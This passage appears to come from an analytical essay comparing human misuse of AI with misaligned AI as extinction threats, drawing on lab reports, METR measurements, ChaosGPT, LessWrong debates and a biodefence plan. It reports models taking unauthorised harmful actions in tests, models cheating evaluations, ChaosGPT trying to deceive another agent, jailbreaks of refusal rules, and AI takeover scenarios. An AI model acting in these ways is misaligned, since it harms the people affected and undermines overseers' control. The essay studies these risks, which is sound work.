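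Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. The models were therefore very unlike Consensus-1, which hides its plans for years. Their behavior did show that an AI can keep attacking for many hours, and get around obstacles, without a human attacker prompting it to continue. Someone planning a long campaign might not have to supervise it every day, or even be alive for all of it, although it is then less clear who the attacker is.

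The incidents also suggest that a human attacker would not need an AI that shared the attacker's aim. Models did harm after people gave them a false description of the situation, deliberately in the 2025 campaign and by mistake in the tests. A false description would be harder to sustain in a campaign to kill survivors, because evidence of mass death would keep accumulating, whereas a break-in looks much the same whether it is an exercise or a crime.

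Anthropic noted in July that OpenAI had disclosed a similar breakout by several of its own models. The configuration mistake does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took actions that nobody had authorised.

Newer models seem to overstep less. Anthropic reports that in a simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are real improvements, but a model that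 stays within its assignment can still do harm if a person assigns it. Preventing that depends on whether the model refuses and whether anyone is monitoring it.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures agents by their time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

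METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, in about 20 months agents would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year.

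The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind the chart and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating also makes some models hard to score. In June, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test or broken its rules.

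Performance on real work may be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

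METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act alone, and that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could work on them at the same time. The Chinese-speaking group's agents could therefore collect documents indefinitely without doing any task that METR would call long.

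Pursuing survivors would involve both kinds of work. Searching many places for people could be split into many short jobs, and a time horizon of a week might be more than enough for each. Keeping the effort supplied for years, while equipment failed and conditions changed, would be one long task with few clear signs of progress. Agents are weaker at that kind of work, and nobody has measured them on anything close to it.

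### Why survivors are harder to reach than servers

Hackers can tolerate failure because a failed break-in uses little electricity and computing time, and they can try again a second later. In the 2025 campaign, most of the roughly 30 targets apparently kept the hackers out, but the group still got what it wanted from some of the others. An attacker who wants to cause human extinction has to succeed nearly everywhere, so the resources needed for another attempt matter much more.

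An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of attacks matters. Luisa Rodriguez's toy calculation has 800 surviving groups. If each round of attacks destroyed one in six of the remaining groups, the expected number left would be below one after 37 rounds. If a round took three days, as it might on a network, the campaign would take less than four months. If a round took a year because the attackers had to travel between continents, the campaign would take 37 years. By then the attackers would be old or dead, and the survivors would have had more than a generation to grow, move or fight back.

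Hackers can also check their results quickly, for example by trying a stolen password. That is one reason the AI's fabrications in 2025 were only a nuisance. No simple test shows that the last survivors are dead. If an AI wrongly reported that nobody was left in a remote region, its operators might have to go there to discover the error, and overlooking a few thousand people just once could be enough for humanity to recover.

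The hackers also relied on their victims to maintain the computers, cables and power supplies that let them attack from home. After a collapse, nobody would maintain that equipment for the attackers.

Autonomous machines could replace some of the travelling, but they need support too. Small battery-powered drones typically fly for less than an hour before someone has to recharge them or swap the battery. Larger aircraft can stay up far longer but need fuel and mechanics. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they depend on maintained roads, charging depots and repair staff. Software can already do much of the flying and driving, so the harder problem is keeping the machines running where nobody maintains roads and power lines or supplies spare parts.

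Anthropic reports that the hackers in the Russian operation stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They identified its hardware and the suppliers it depended on. AI helped them copy the design, but it did not help them reproduce the factories that make the parts.

Physical skills may not improve at the rate of METR's headline figure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving, and found broadly similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

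People armed with AI come closest to posing the same threat as a misaligned AI just after a first strike, while networks and power stations still work. A few people with AI agents could then do further damage from a distance, some of it physical. Anthropic reports that in one of the criminal cases, hackers who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. RAND has suggested that if robots become common, attackers might hijack those too. Such attacks would add to the deaths among people who rely on connected services, and might speed up the collapse. They would do the least harm to people who live far from any network, who are also the people a pandemic is most likely to miss.

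## ChaosGPT and AI agents ordered to destroy humanity

In April 2023, someone told an AI agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model divide a goal into tasks and work through them, and it was supposed to keep running until it succeeded. The hackers of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, gave their agents limited jobs, such as copying a ministry's files.

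According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, read about a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and concluded that it should tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It recruited a second AI agent to do research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed, and went back to searching. By the time the article appeared, the campaign had produced two tweets on an account with 19 followers. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT had planned to use only legal means to manipulate people.

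Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) explain in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that ChaosGPT failed because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *ChaosGPT* believed that the agent's memory would not outlast the session, so switching off the laptop would end the attempt. Of the four features in the extinction profile, ChaosGPT had only the aim.

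People who predict extinction from misaligned AI find it hardest to explain why an AI would aim to destroy humanity, but a person gave ChaosGPT that aim by typing it in. Soon afterwards, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the skill and the means to build one on purpose. He expects that people will be able to set an AI's goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a terrible one.

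Giving an order also takes little patience. Amodei's best objection to his own fears about biological attacks was that most disturbed people would not spend months preparing one, but an agent could do that work for them. The person giving the order might not even want anyone dead. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, cites ChaosGPT as an example of people doing things just to see what happens. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a dangerous agent might also be released by people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, people who have lost their livelihoods to automation, or people so attached to a chatbot that they want to set it free. More people might therefore release a dangerous agent than would join a cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

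### Adviser or agent

The danger such an order poses to survivors depends on what the AI can do without the person who gave the order. An AI that only gives advice might make the first strike much worse, but its users would have to carry out any later strikes, so the attack would end when they died, went to prison or ran out of supplies.

If the AI can carry on without its users, it meets RAND's fourth requirement and poses the same extinction threat as a misaligned AI. The death of the person who gave the order would not help survivors. But such an AI could already threaten everyone by itself, and a person's order is only one way it might come to do so. Misuse therefore does not seem to be a separate extinction threat, because AI is either too weak to kill every survivor or strong enough to be dangerous without a human attacker.

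Real systems could fall between the two. An agent might outlast its user by a few months, running on machines and power supplies that had survived the attack but that it could not replace. It could be far too weak to take over a working world against armies and rival AIs. After a human attack had wrecked that world, it might still be able to kill some of the survivors. The person would then have contributed more than a motive, since the AI could not have caused the initial disaster alone.

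This middle range is probably narrow, because the collapse would also cut off the agent's electricity and spare parts. A few months of extra endurance matters most when a first strike has already killed almost everyone.

### The argument on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, argued over a version of this dilemma in 2024. A software developer who posts as YonatanK had written that, for the average human, AI under someone's control is just as lethal as misaligned AI. YonatanK compared misalignment to the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and successful alignment to a bomb that works as designed and that someone then drops on your city.

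One reader replied that misuse becomes an extinction-level problem only when AIs are very powerful, and that by then AIs acting on their own are a problem too. The reader did not think this made misuse unimportant, because nobody gets to try again after extinction, so people have to deal with both dangers if both are significant, even if one is larger. In the reader's view, misuse becomes important if alignment is very easy, but preventing it doesn't help if alignment is hard.

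YonatanK agreed that the danger of misuse was no argument against the danger of misaligned AI, but rejected the assumption that a catastrophe has to begin with an AI that can do enormous damage by itself. It could begin with groups of people whom nobody now considers a threat. New weapons would give them the means to kill on a very large scale, and an economy that no longer needed human labour would give them a motive. The automation involved might fall well short of artificial general intelligence.

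YonatanK and the reader were partly arguing about different outcomes. The killers YonatanK describes want to eliminate their rivals and stop once the population falls to the size they prefer, so they leave survivors on purpose. The reader's claim was about extinction. The record of cults, laboratory trials and hacking campaigns mostly supports that claim, because the people involved all depended on a working society.

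The clearest exception is a weapon that needs no second strike, such as the persistent organism that Moulange worries about. An AI that only answered questions could help create it.

### If alignment succeeds

Even when AI exists that could kill everyone by itself, misalignment is not necessarily the main danger. An AI can have that ability without having the goal of using it, and its developers may have succeeded in making it do what they say. What happens then depends on who gives the orders.

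Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AI which always tries to do what its operators want would also create catastrophic risks, mainly by giving those operators power. *Alignment is not all you need* calls this the power distribution problem and treats it as one that would remain even if every country agreed to use only obedient AI.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) describes how obedient AIs could lead to disaster. Herd expects the first very capable AIs to follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values. If nobody stops the technology from spreading, more and more people will control an AI that can improve itself in secret. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the first attacker is likely to be one of the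 worst of these people, because decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction. Herd thinks the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

A commenter pointed out a tension in this story. Herd doubts that the first owners of such an AI could easily prevent everyone else from building one, yet he assumes that a later attacker could defeat all the others, which should be harder. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but he worried that responsible people would put off acting because it was dangerous and bloody, leaving the decision to someone with fewer scruples. In a later addition, he concluded that the first groups to control such AI would probably see this coming and act early.

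The danger depends heavily on how many people control such systems. Suppose that alignment has succeeded, and that each owner of an AI capable of killing everyone has a one in 10,000 chance per year of ordering it to do so. With five owners, the chance that at least one gives the order within ten years is about 0.5%. With a thousand owners, it is about 63%. If alignment had a 10% chance of failing catastrophically, misalignment would be the larger danger with five owners and the smaller one with a thousand. These odds are made up, and they assume that nobody could stop the attack, but knowing that powerful AI exists is clearly not enough to tell which danger is greater.

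Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a few such AIs controlled by different governments. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine nuclear powers. Deterrence is weaker against an owner who is ready to die, and weaker still if nobody can tell where an attack came from.

Worrying mainly about misuse also requires two assumptions, according to Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The first is that AI advances gradually enough for people using dangerous systems to be the main actors for years. If an AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within a few weeks, human attackers would have little time to use it. The second is that the dangerous systems are aligned or limited enough that misalignment does not overshadow misuse.

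Alignment could also succeed for some developers and fail for others. Byrnes expects a future with both closely supervised AIs and out-of-control ones that ruthlessly seek power, because he doubts that the number of reckless people will ever fall to zero. People would then face misuse and misalignment at the same time.

Some critics suggest that alignment research does more harm than good. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies to the argument that malicious people gain more from controllable AI than society does. He says alignment should be compared with a world in which AI develops at its normal rate and nobody aligns it. Many of the harms his opponent lists, such as wider surveillance, would arise in that world too, so they do not count against alignment. The list also omits a misalignment catastrophe, which alignment is mainly meant to prevent. His reply does not prove that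 alignment makes people safer overall, but it shows that a critic would have to estimate the harms alignment adds and weigh them against the catastrophe it might prevent.

The survivor asymmetry affects how to weigh that estimate. If catastrophic misuse usually left survivors who could rebuild, and misaligned AI did not, alignment might be worth having even if it made a catastrophe of some kind slightly more likely. This argument would not hold for an obedient AI that kept killing after its owner died.

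### Whose attack it would be

Martin defines misuse as harm from human decisions about AI, excluding catastrophes in which an AI clearly and directly works against its operators. An AI obeying an order to kill everyone therefore counts as misuse, however independently it acts. He divides misuse further by outcome. Extinction by AI-driven weapons is "war" if it happens in a war and "decay" otherwise, so a lone killer's attack would share a category with failing infrastructure and the spread of misinformation.

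Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. They call ChaosGPT a rogue AI but discuss it under malicious use, because someone deliberately made it that way. They reserve the rogue AI category for systems that escape control because of problems such as flawed objectives or drifting goals.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort AI-related omnicides by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Their categories are unintentional killing and intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself, and a case belongs to the first category it fits. They borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person is still a murderer if others die as well. A plan to kill a few people therefore counts as intentional omnicide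 if nearly everyone dies because of it.

The three schemes classify an AI the same way if it does exactly what a murderer tells it to do, but differently if it goes beyond its orders.

| Case | Martin | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to kill everyone, and it obeys | Misuse | Malicious use | Intentional, by an individual |
| A person orders an AI to kill some people, and it kills everyone against that person's wishes | Not misuse | Has elements of malicious use and rogue AI | Intentional, by an individual |
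| Nobody orders any killing, and an AI kills everyone | Not misuse | Usually rogue AI | Intentional, by AI, or unintentional |

These schemes are meant to identify causes, so none of them sorts attacks by how long they would last. Bengio comes closer when he defines a potentially rogue AI by what it could do. His definition covers any autonomous system that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity, whether or not somebody told it to.

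An attack that begins as misuse can also become a loss of control. At first, the owner of an obedient agent could call it off, as the user of ChaosGPT presumably could. If the owner then died and nobody else could redirect or stop the agent, people would have lost control of it, even though it was still doing what its owner wanted. The fact that a person gave the order matters for prevention, because someone might have noticed that person or denied them access, but survivors would face the same agent whether or not a person had given the order.

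### Whether an AI would obey

A human attacker needs an AI that will go along with the attack, a constraint that a misaligned AI doesn't face. When ChaosGPT asked another agent for help, the agent refused. Developers have since made some of these refusals explicit. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the document setting out the character of Anthropic's Claude models now requires them not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the document relies mostly on judgment but sets a few fixed rules for especially high-stakes behaviour, because such rules are more predictable and easier to test.

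A written rule helps only if the model follows it and understands what it is doing. Bengio observed in 2023 that people had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. A model might also play along with an order to destroy humanity because it sounds like fiction. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during tests made a similar mistake. Refusal is probably a strong defence against someone who openly asks a well-trained model to kill everybody, but a weaker one against someone whose requests don't reveal their purpose.

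Much of the LessWrong argument depends on a separate question, whether future AI will refuse its own owner's orders. YonatanK considered the possibility that AI can only be aligned by making it generally reluctant to harm people, in which case an AI that was safe for its owner would also refuse to massacre everybody else. But YonatanK expected rational competitors in a winner-take-all race to avoid such limits as long as they had an alternative. Anthropic's constitution is some evidence against this, since a leading developer has chosen to limit its models while competing hard.

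Making an AI refuse orders has its own risks. Under Herd's post, one commenter objected to giving a very powerful AI fixed values, because nobody could correct it if those values turned out to be wrong. Another wanted an artificial conscience that would stop an AI from killing but still let people shut it down. Preventing killing and allowing human control can conflict, because an AI that resists its owner's worst orders may need some way to tell them apart from legitimate corrections. If it couldn't, either murderers could use it or it would be hard to correct.

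### Whether the attacker could get a strong enough AI

A misaligned AI that threatens the world is assumed to be very capable already, whereas a human attacker would have to obtain such a system. ChaosGPT accessed its language model, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have cut it off. An attacker who wanted an AI to outlast its owner could not rely on a company for access, and would need their own copy of the model and their own hardware to run it.

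Bengio expected falling hardware prices and open-source development to make this easier. Models that anyone can download have become much stronger, though they remain some months behind the best closed ones. An ordinary attacker would therefore probably not be the first to have a self-sufficient AI, and whoever had one first would have some time to prepare. That lead helps only if they use it for defence, and it would disappear if someone stole the most advanced system.

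Critch and Tsimerman's story about individual attackers does little to address this difficulty. In it, simulated worlds become popular, violent fantasies spread, and several groups rehearse a global attack in simulation until they have worked out every problem. Then they carry it out, and most or all humans die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow. The story does not describe defenders rehearsing with the same technology, or what happens to the survivors if some people live. It shows how a shared wish to kill everyone might grow, although the historical record gives little reason to expect this. It explains much less about how a small group would kill the remaining survivors.

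AI developers and the governments that can compel them have the easiest access to the strongest systems. They also have more to lose than almost anybody else. This makes a deliberate attempt at extinction less likely, since the few people who want everyone dead will mostly have weaker AI than those developers and governments, but it does much less to prevent an attempt to rule the world.

### Rulers who mean to survive

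Attackers who want power have to survive their own attack. One objection to YonatanK's argument was apparently that the attackers would have to be suicidal, and YonatanK replied by asking why, if an AI could also provide them with a vaccine. In this scenario, the winners kill their rivals and perhaps most of the population, then stop developing AI because it is no longer worth the risk. YonatanK argues that the Earth is good at supporting small human populations, so the AI would only have to be capable enough to make the killing possible and life afterwards tolerable.

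A ruling group of 10,000 people would be above the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, even if nobody else survived. Luisa Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not in a range that includes groups of this size, but her estimate is for survivors of a collapse, and this group would still have its machines, medicine and food supply. Its plan would also give it strong reasons to survive. Humanity would probably continue, though almost everyone now alive would be dead.

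Most rulers would have no reason to kill on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more familiar danger, in which governments use AI to watch their populations and suppress opposition. Past dictators needed millions of officials and soldiers, some of whom could refuse. With AI forces, an ever smaller group could control everyone else. A dictator's death has often given people a chance to change the regime, but a human conqueror's old age would be less of a limit if heirs inherited an AI system that kept working whoever was in charge.

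Martin considers stable global totalitarianism fairly implausible but rates its severity as moderate to high. He has not seen good evidence that AI gives totalitarian governments the extreme advantage over other countries that these scenarios usually require. He ranks war higher, with high severity and moderate plausibility, because there are clear routes to mass destruction and many precedents. He says his ratings are based on intuition.

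Rulers could misuse obedient AI even if it isn't common, and a rule against AI helping them may be one of the few checks left. Claude is supposed to refuse to help concentrate illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks, according to a summary of its constitution on the website The Gentle Light. A government or company that trained its own model could leave out such a rule.

A permanent tyranny would still be an existential catastrophe. Its subjects would be in much the same position as people living under a misaligned AI that was not trying to kill them. But human rulers might quarrel, lose interest or take pity on their subjects, and their children might want something else. AI enforcers built to preserve the founders' wishes could remove much of the hope that such changes would end the tyranny.

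Rulers who want to survive can also miscalculate. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company at war with its government releases a pathogen, keeps a vaccine for its own staff and uses it as a bargaining chip. The negotiations fail and most of humanity dies. In another, states program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines, and each response triggers a larger one. Nobody in that war wants to end humanity, but the drones keep fighting as people die out, until few remain who could call them off.

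## The four-pillar plan for surviving a biological attack

The number of people who survive an attack depends partly on what defenders have prepared. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's plan, which he first described publicly in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, is meant to protect most people even from a disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it. He puts the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1 to 3%, and his team thinks the plan could at least halve that risk.

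### Masks, buildings, early warning and medicine

The plan relies on cheap, simple equipment because a defence has to reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks. The first three pillars are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the fourth, medicine, can end the emergency.

The first pillar is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They last about 20 years in storage, and someone can wear one for six months before changing the filters. Each has a protection factor of 100, meaning it stops 99% of particles. If two people both wear masks that also filter exhaled air, the factors multiply to 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles.

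Wiblin paid about $50 for his mask, but Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. At that price, masks for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million. Masks for all Americans would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million for each year of shelf life. By comparison, the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence. Snyder-Beattie estimates that masks for everyone on Earth would cost $50 billion to $100 billion.

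People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so the second pillar is clean indoor air. One option is a germ-killing vapour that theatres already use in fog machines. Experiments in military barracks in the 1940s found that such vapours cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in real buildings, where air moves in and out. Filters can reduce germs further, and about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a very fine filter. Most of this existed only on paper in 2025, and nobody was working on it full-time.

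The third pillar is early detection. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, reads the genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 American sites. It looks for anything unusual, so it can notice a disease that no doctor has thought to test for. It expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it. Snyder-Beattie wants it to become far more sensitive, but detecting a disease when a tenth as many people have caught it takes roughly ten times as much sampling.

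Vaccines and drugs are the fourth pillar. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and vaccine developers now aim for 100 days. Snyder-Beattie thinks even 100 days is too slow without the other pillars, because by his figures one variant of the virus infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks.

### Why biology might favour the defender

Most experts have assumed that biology favours the attacker. Snyder-Beattie agrees about cost, and estimates that protecting a country against one disease can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the pathogen. But he thinks a country willing to pay could protect most of its people from a disease, whereas for most of the nuclear age no amount of spending would have protected a city from missiles.

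His main reason is that people live apart. If an attacker and a defender could both release whatever they liked into a box with one person inside, he expects the attacker to win. With ten people in ten connected boxes, the defender might lose the first person but could wall off the rest. Germs can't get through a good filter, and they are too small to withstand much heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectant.

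He also makes a more speculative argument about medicine, which he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself needs delicate molecular machinery to take in materials and assemble them. Some molecule should be able to jam that machinery without harming people, much as antibiotics do with bacteria. The defender also moves second, so they can study the finished pathogen and attack it in several ways at once. Poisons don't give attackers the same advantage as pathogens do, because they don't multiply and someone has to deliver them to every victim.

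The wrench hypothesis includes no estimate of how long the search for such a molecule would take. Scientists have been looking for an HIV vaccine for 40 years, and Snyder-Beattie does not expect rapid, made-to-order drugs within the two and a half years he allows for the rest of the plan. A cure found after civilisation has collapsed might be impossible to manufacture, so the long-run advantage depends on masks and clean buildings keeping enough people at work.

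### If the attacker strikes again

Wiblin asked whether the plan assumed that somebody had stopped the attacker, who might otherwise release a new disease every month. Snyder-Beattie said it did. He expects stronger countries to crush a state that launched such an attack, and the whole world to hunt for a terrorist, who would find it hard to keep working even in hiding. He said a hidden AI would be harder to stop, but he considered the assumption reasonably safe overall.

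The masks would still be useful if he were wrong. They work whichever germ is in the air, so a mask someone bought for the first attack works against the second. By then people would also have practice wearing them. The main limit is supplies, since a campaign lasting years would require spare filters and eventually a factory to make them.

Clean buildings are similarly general, but they need regular deliveries and electricity, which is one reason Snyder-Beattie wants essential workers, such as those who run power stations, to have masks first. Wastewater monitoring can also detect a second disease, though an early warning adds less once everybody is taking precautions.

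Researchers have to start again with each new pathogen. If a new one arrived every month and every cure took 100 days, people would always be waiting for about three cures, even with a separate team working on each. Some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so a second vaccine might be harder to make than the first if trade had broken down by then.

Food might be less of a limit than one would expect. Snyder-Beattie's team concluded that even if every crop died and none could ever grow again, the United States could feed its whole population for 500 years on bacteria grown on natural gas. This would take about 15% of the country's gas production and roughly $500 billion of new factories, and existing food stocks would last at least 18 months while people built them. Many European countries have closer to six months of food, and poorer countries may have neither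 the stocks nor the gas. A country could therefore outlast a small group of attackers by centuries if it kept its industry, but otherwise it might not outlast them at all.

Stockpiles could also prevent some attacks. Snyder-Beattie suggests that biological weapons would be less attractive to an AI if the population were well defended, which he calls deterrence by denial. Stockpiles should also deter the patient human attackers Jeff Kaufman worries about, who would strike only if they could kill everyone. A well-defended population would do little to deter someone like Asahara, who kept ordering attacks after many had failed.

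The plan is for a biological catastrophe alone. Snyder-Beattie said it would not be robust if a war had also wrecked the country's infrastructure, though stored masks would still help.

### Refuges that already exist

Some people would probably survive even if nobody carried out the plan. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) examined proposals to build permanently staffed shelters and found that the world already had rough equivalents. Switzerland had bunker space for its entire population, and the US Navy had 59 nuclear submarines, most with crews of more than 100. There were also more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

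These groups differ in how long they could hold out. The Swiss bunkers held about four and a half months of food, and American submarines could stay underwater for more than 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) argues that modified submarines could supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years. Isolated peoples don't depend on stored supplies and already live without modern technology.

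Beckstead was nevertheless sceptical about building more refuges. A new refuge would matter only if its occupants survived and could help civilisation recover when people elsewhere could not, and he found few catastrophes in which that would happen. Most would either leave many other survivors or kill the people in the refuge too. He put runaway AI in the second group, because an enemy that powerful could probably destroy any survivors easily. An engineered pandemic was one of only two cases in which he thought people in refuges might be the last ones alive, and he considered even that very doubtful.

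A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, uses his paper to argue that funders should give biological risks a lower priority. ("Sardines" is slang for submariners.) According to the post, at least a few hundred or a few thousand people in places like bunkers and submarines would survive even a terrible pandemic and could rebuild over many generations, whereas a malevolent superintelligence could probably hunt everyone down.

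The post moves too quickly from survival to recovery. Beckstead discusses the view that industrial society might never have appeared without a particular set of cultural practices. If that is right, a few isolated peoples could keep the species alive without ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Submarine crews know more about modern technology, but American crews were then almost entirely male.

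The post also assumes that nobody behind the pandemic would attack again. Human attackers might, but they would face the same shortages as people in bunkers, and would have no stores unless they had prepared their own. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* is more hopeful than Beckstead and argues that self-sufficient refuges could also protect their occupants from hostile people after a catastrophe. That seems plausible against a small group with dwindling supplies, but much less so against an AI with its own industry, which could wait until the refuge failed.

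### Killing 90% and killing 99%

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that it would be extremely hard to wipe out humanity. He expects the damage from an attack to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort grows, so that each further increase near the top takes much more effort. In the comments, he guessed that killing 99% of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that it was probably closer to twice as hard.

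The gap between the two guesses widens with each further tenfold cut in population if the factor stays constant. Killing 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people, and five more tenfold cuts would leave 8,000, close to the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction. Reaching 8,000 survivors would be 100,000 times as hard as killing 90% if each cut multiplied the effort by ten, but only 32 times as hard if each cut doubled it. Neither man claimed that the factor stays constant, and Greenblatt specifically expected it not to.

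Greenblatt's reason was economic. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its opponents. If their resources shrink in proportion, the AI now has about twice as much as the survivors combined and can outgrow them. This advantage would make the survivors easier to kill, and the AI could have a decent chance of killing them all if it wanted to.

This reasoning applies only to an attacker whose own economy survives the attack. That could be an AI with robots and factories, or perhaps a state that had protected its own people, but not a cult that relied on the society it had just destroyed. The cult would weaken as it searched for survivors who were increasingly hard to reach, so Barak's guess seems closer to the truth in that case, and may even be too low.

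They also disagreed about how many defenders it takes to match an attacker. Barak thought 5,000 experts preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. Greenblatt replied that for the worst organisms the attackers' advantage could be well over 100 to one, at least for a time, so 5,000 might be too few. Another commenter doubted that 50 experts could kill most of humanity, unless people kept trying after seeing early attempts kill relatively few.

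Greenblatt added that an AI might need to kill only 90% of people, or fewer, to take over, and that its eventual defeat would comfort few people if it had killed that many first. Barak agreed that this was not reassuring. But a human attacker who wants extinction would fail by killing only 90%, and the 800 million survivors would have strong reason to find whoever was responsible.

### Whose side other AI systems are on

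Barak argues more broadly that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its more than 50 nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today much stronger countries contain it. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence could be contained the same way, as long as the AI working for defenders greatly outweighs the AI working for attackers. He writes that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

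People who misuse AI face roughly the world Barak describes. When a murderer gives an order to one copy of a model, or retrains a copy he has downloaded, the copies that hospitals and governments use stay the same. Those copies can keep designing drugs, monitoring wastewater and looking for him.

Misalignment can spread much further, because a fault from training is in every copy of the model. A commenter under Barak's post argued that if developers fail to align their AIs, even different systems will end up misaligned "for the same reason". In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, leaving humanity with no capable AI on its side. Snyder-Beattie worries about a hidden AI that claims to be developing medicines while it prepares the next weapon. People in that position would have to distrust the AI help they needed most, but masks and air filters would still work.

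Another commenter replied that AIs from different companies would probably have different values. Misaligned AIs with different goals might well fight each other or expose each other's plans. But an AI that opposes another misaligned AI does not necessarily care about humanity, so such conflict protects people less than having AI that reliably does what they ask.

Friendly AI would not guarantee safety against human attackers either. Snyder-Beattie points out that designing a weapon mostly takes information, while protecting people means manufacturing physical things. A hostile AI might therefore design many weapons before a smarter, friendly one could get enough masks made. Wiblin joked that an aligned superintelligence, if asked how to survive, would tell people to wear masks, and Snyder-Beattie added that it would wish they had made some. Snyder-Beattie concludes that people should build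 the defences now, since they require only existing technology.

Another objection to Barak is that defenders have to succeed against every dangerous technology. One commenter expected AI to compress a century of progress into about five years, and doubted that defenders could keep up with every weapon that resulted. To use invented numbers, defenders with a 95% chance of coping with each of ten such technologies would have only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten. Barak answered that he was claiming only that people should be able to hold off misaligned AIs that were completely outmatched, and was not promising safety. The objection also applies to misuse, although a weapon that defenders failed to stop could kill millions without causing extinction.

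### How long the defenders' lead lasts

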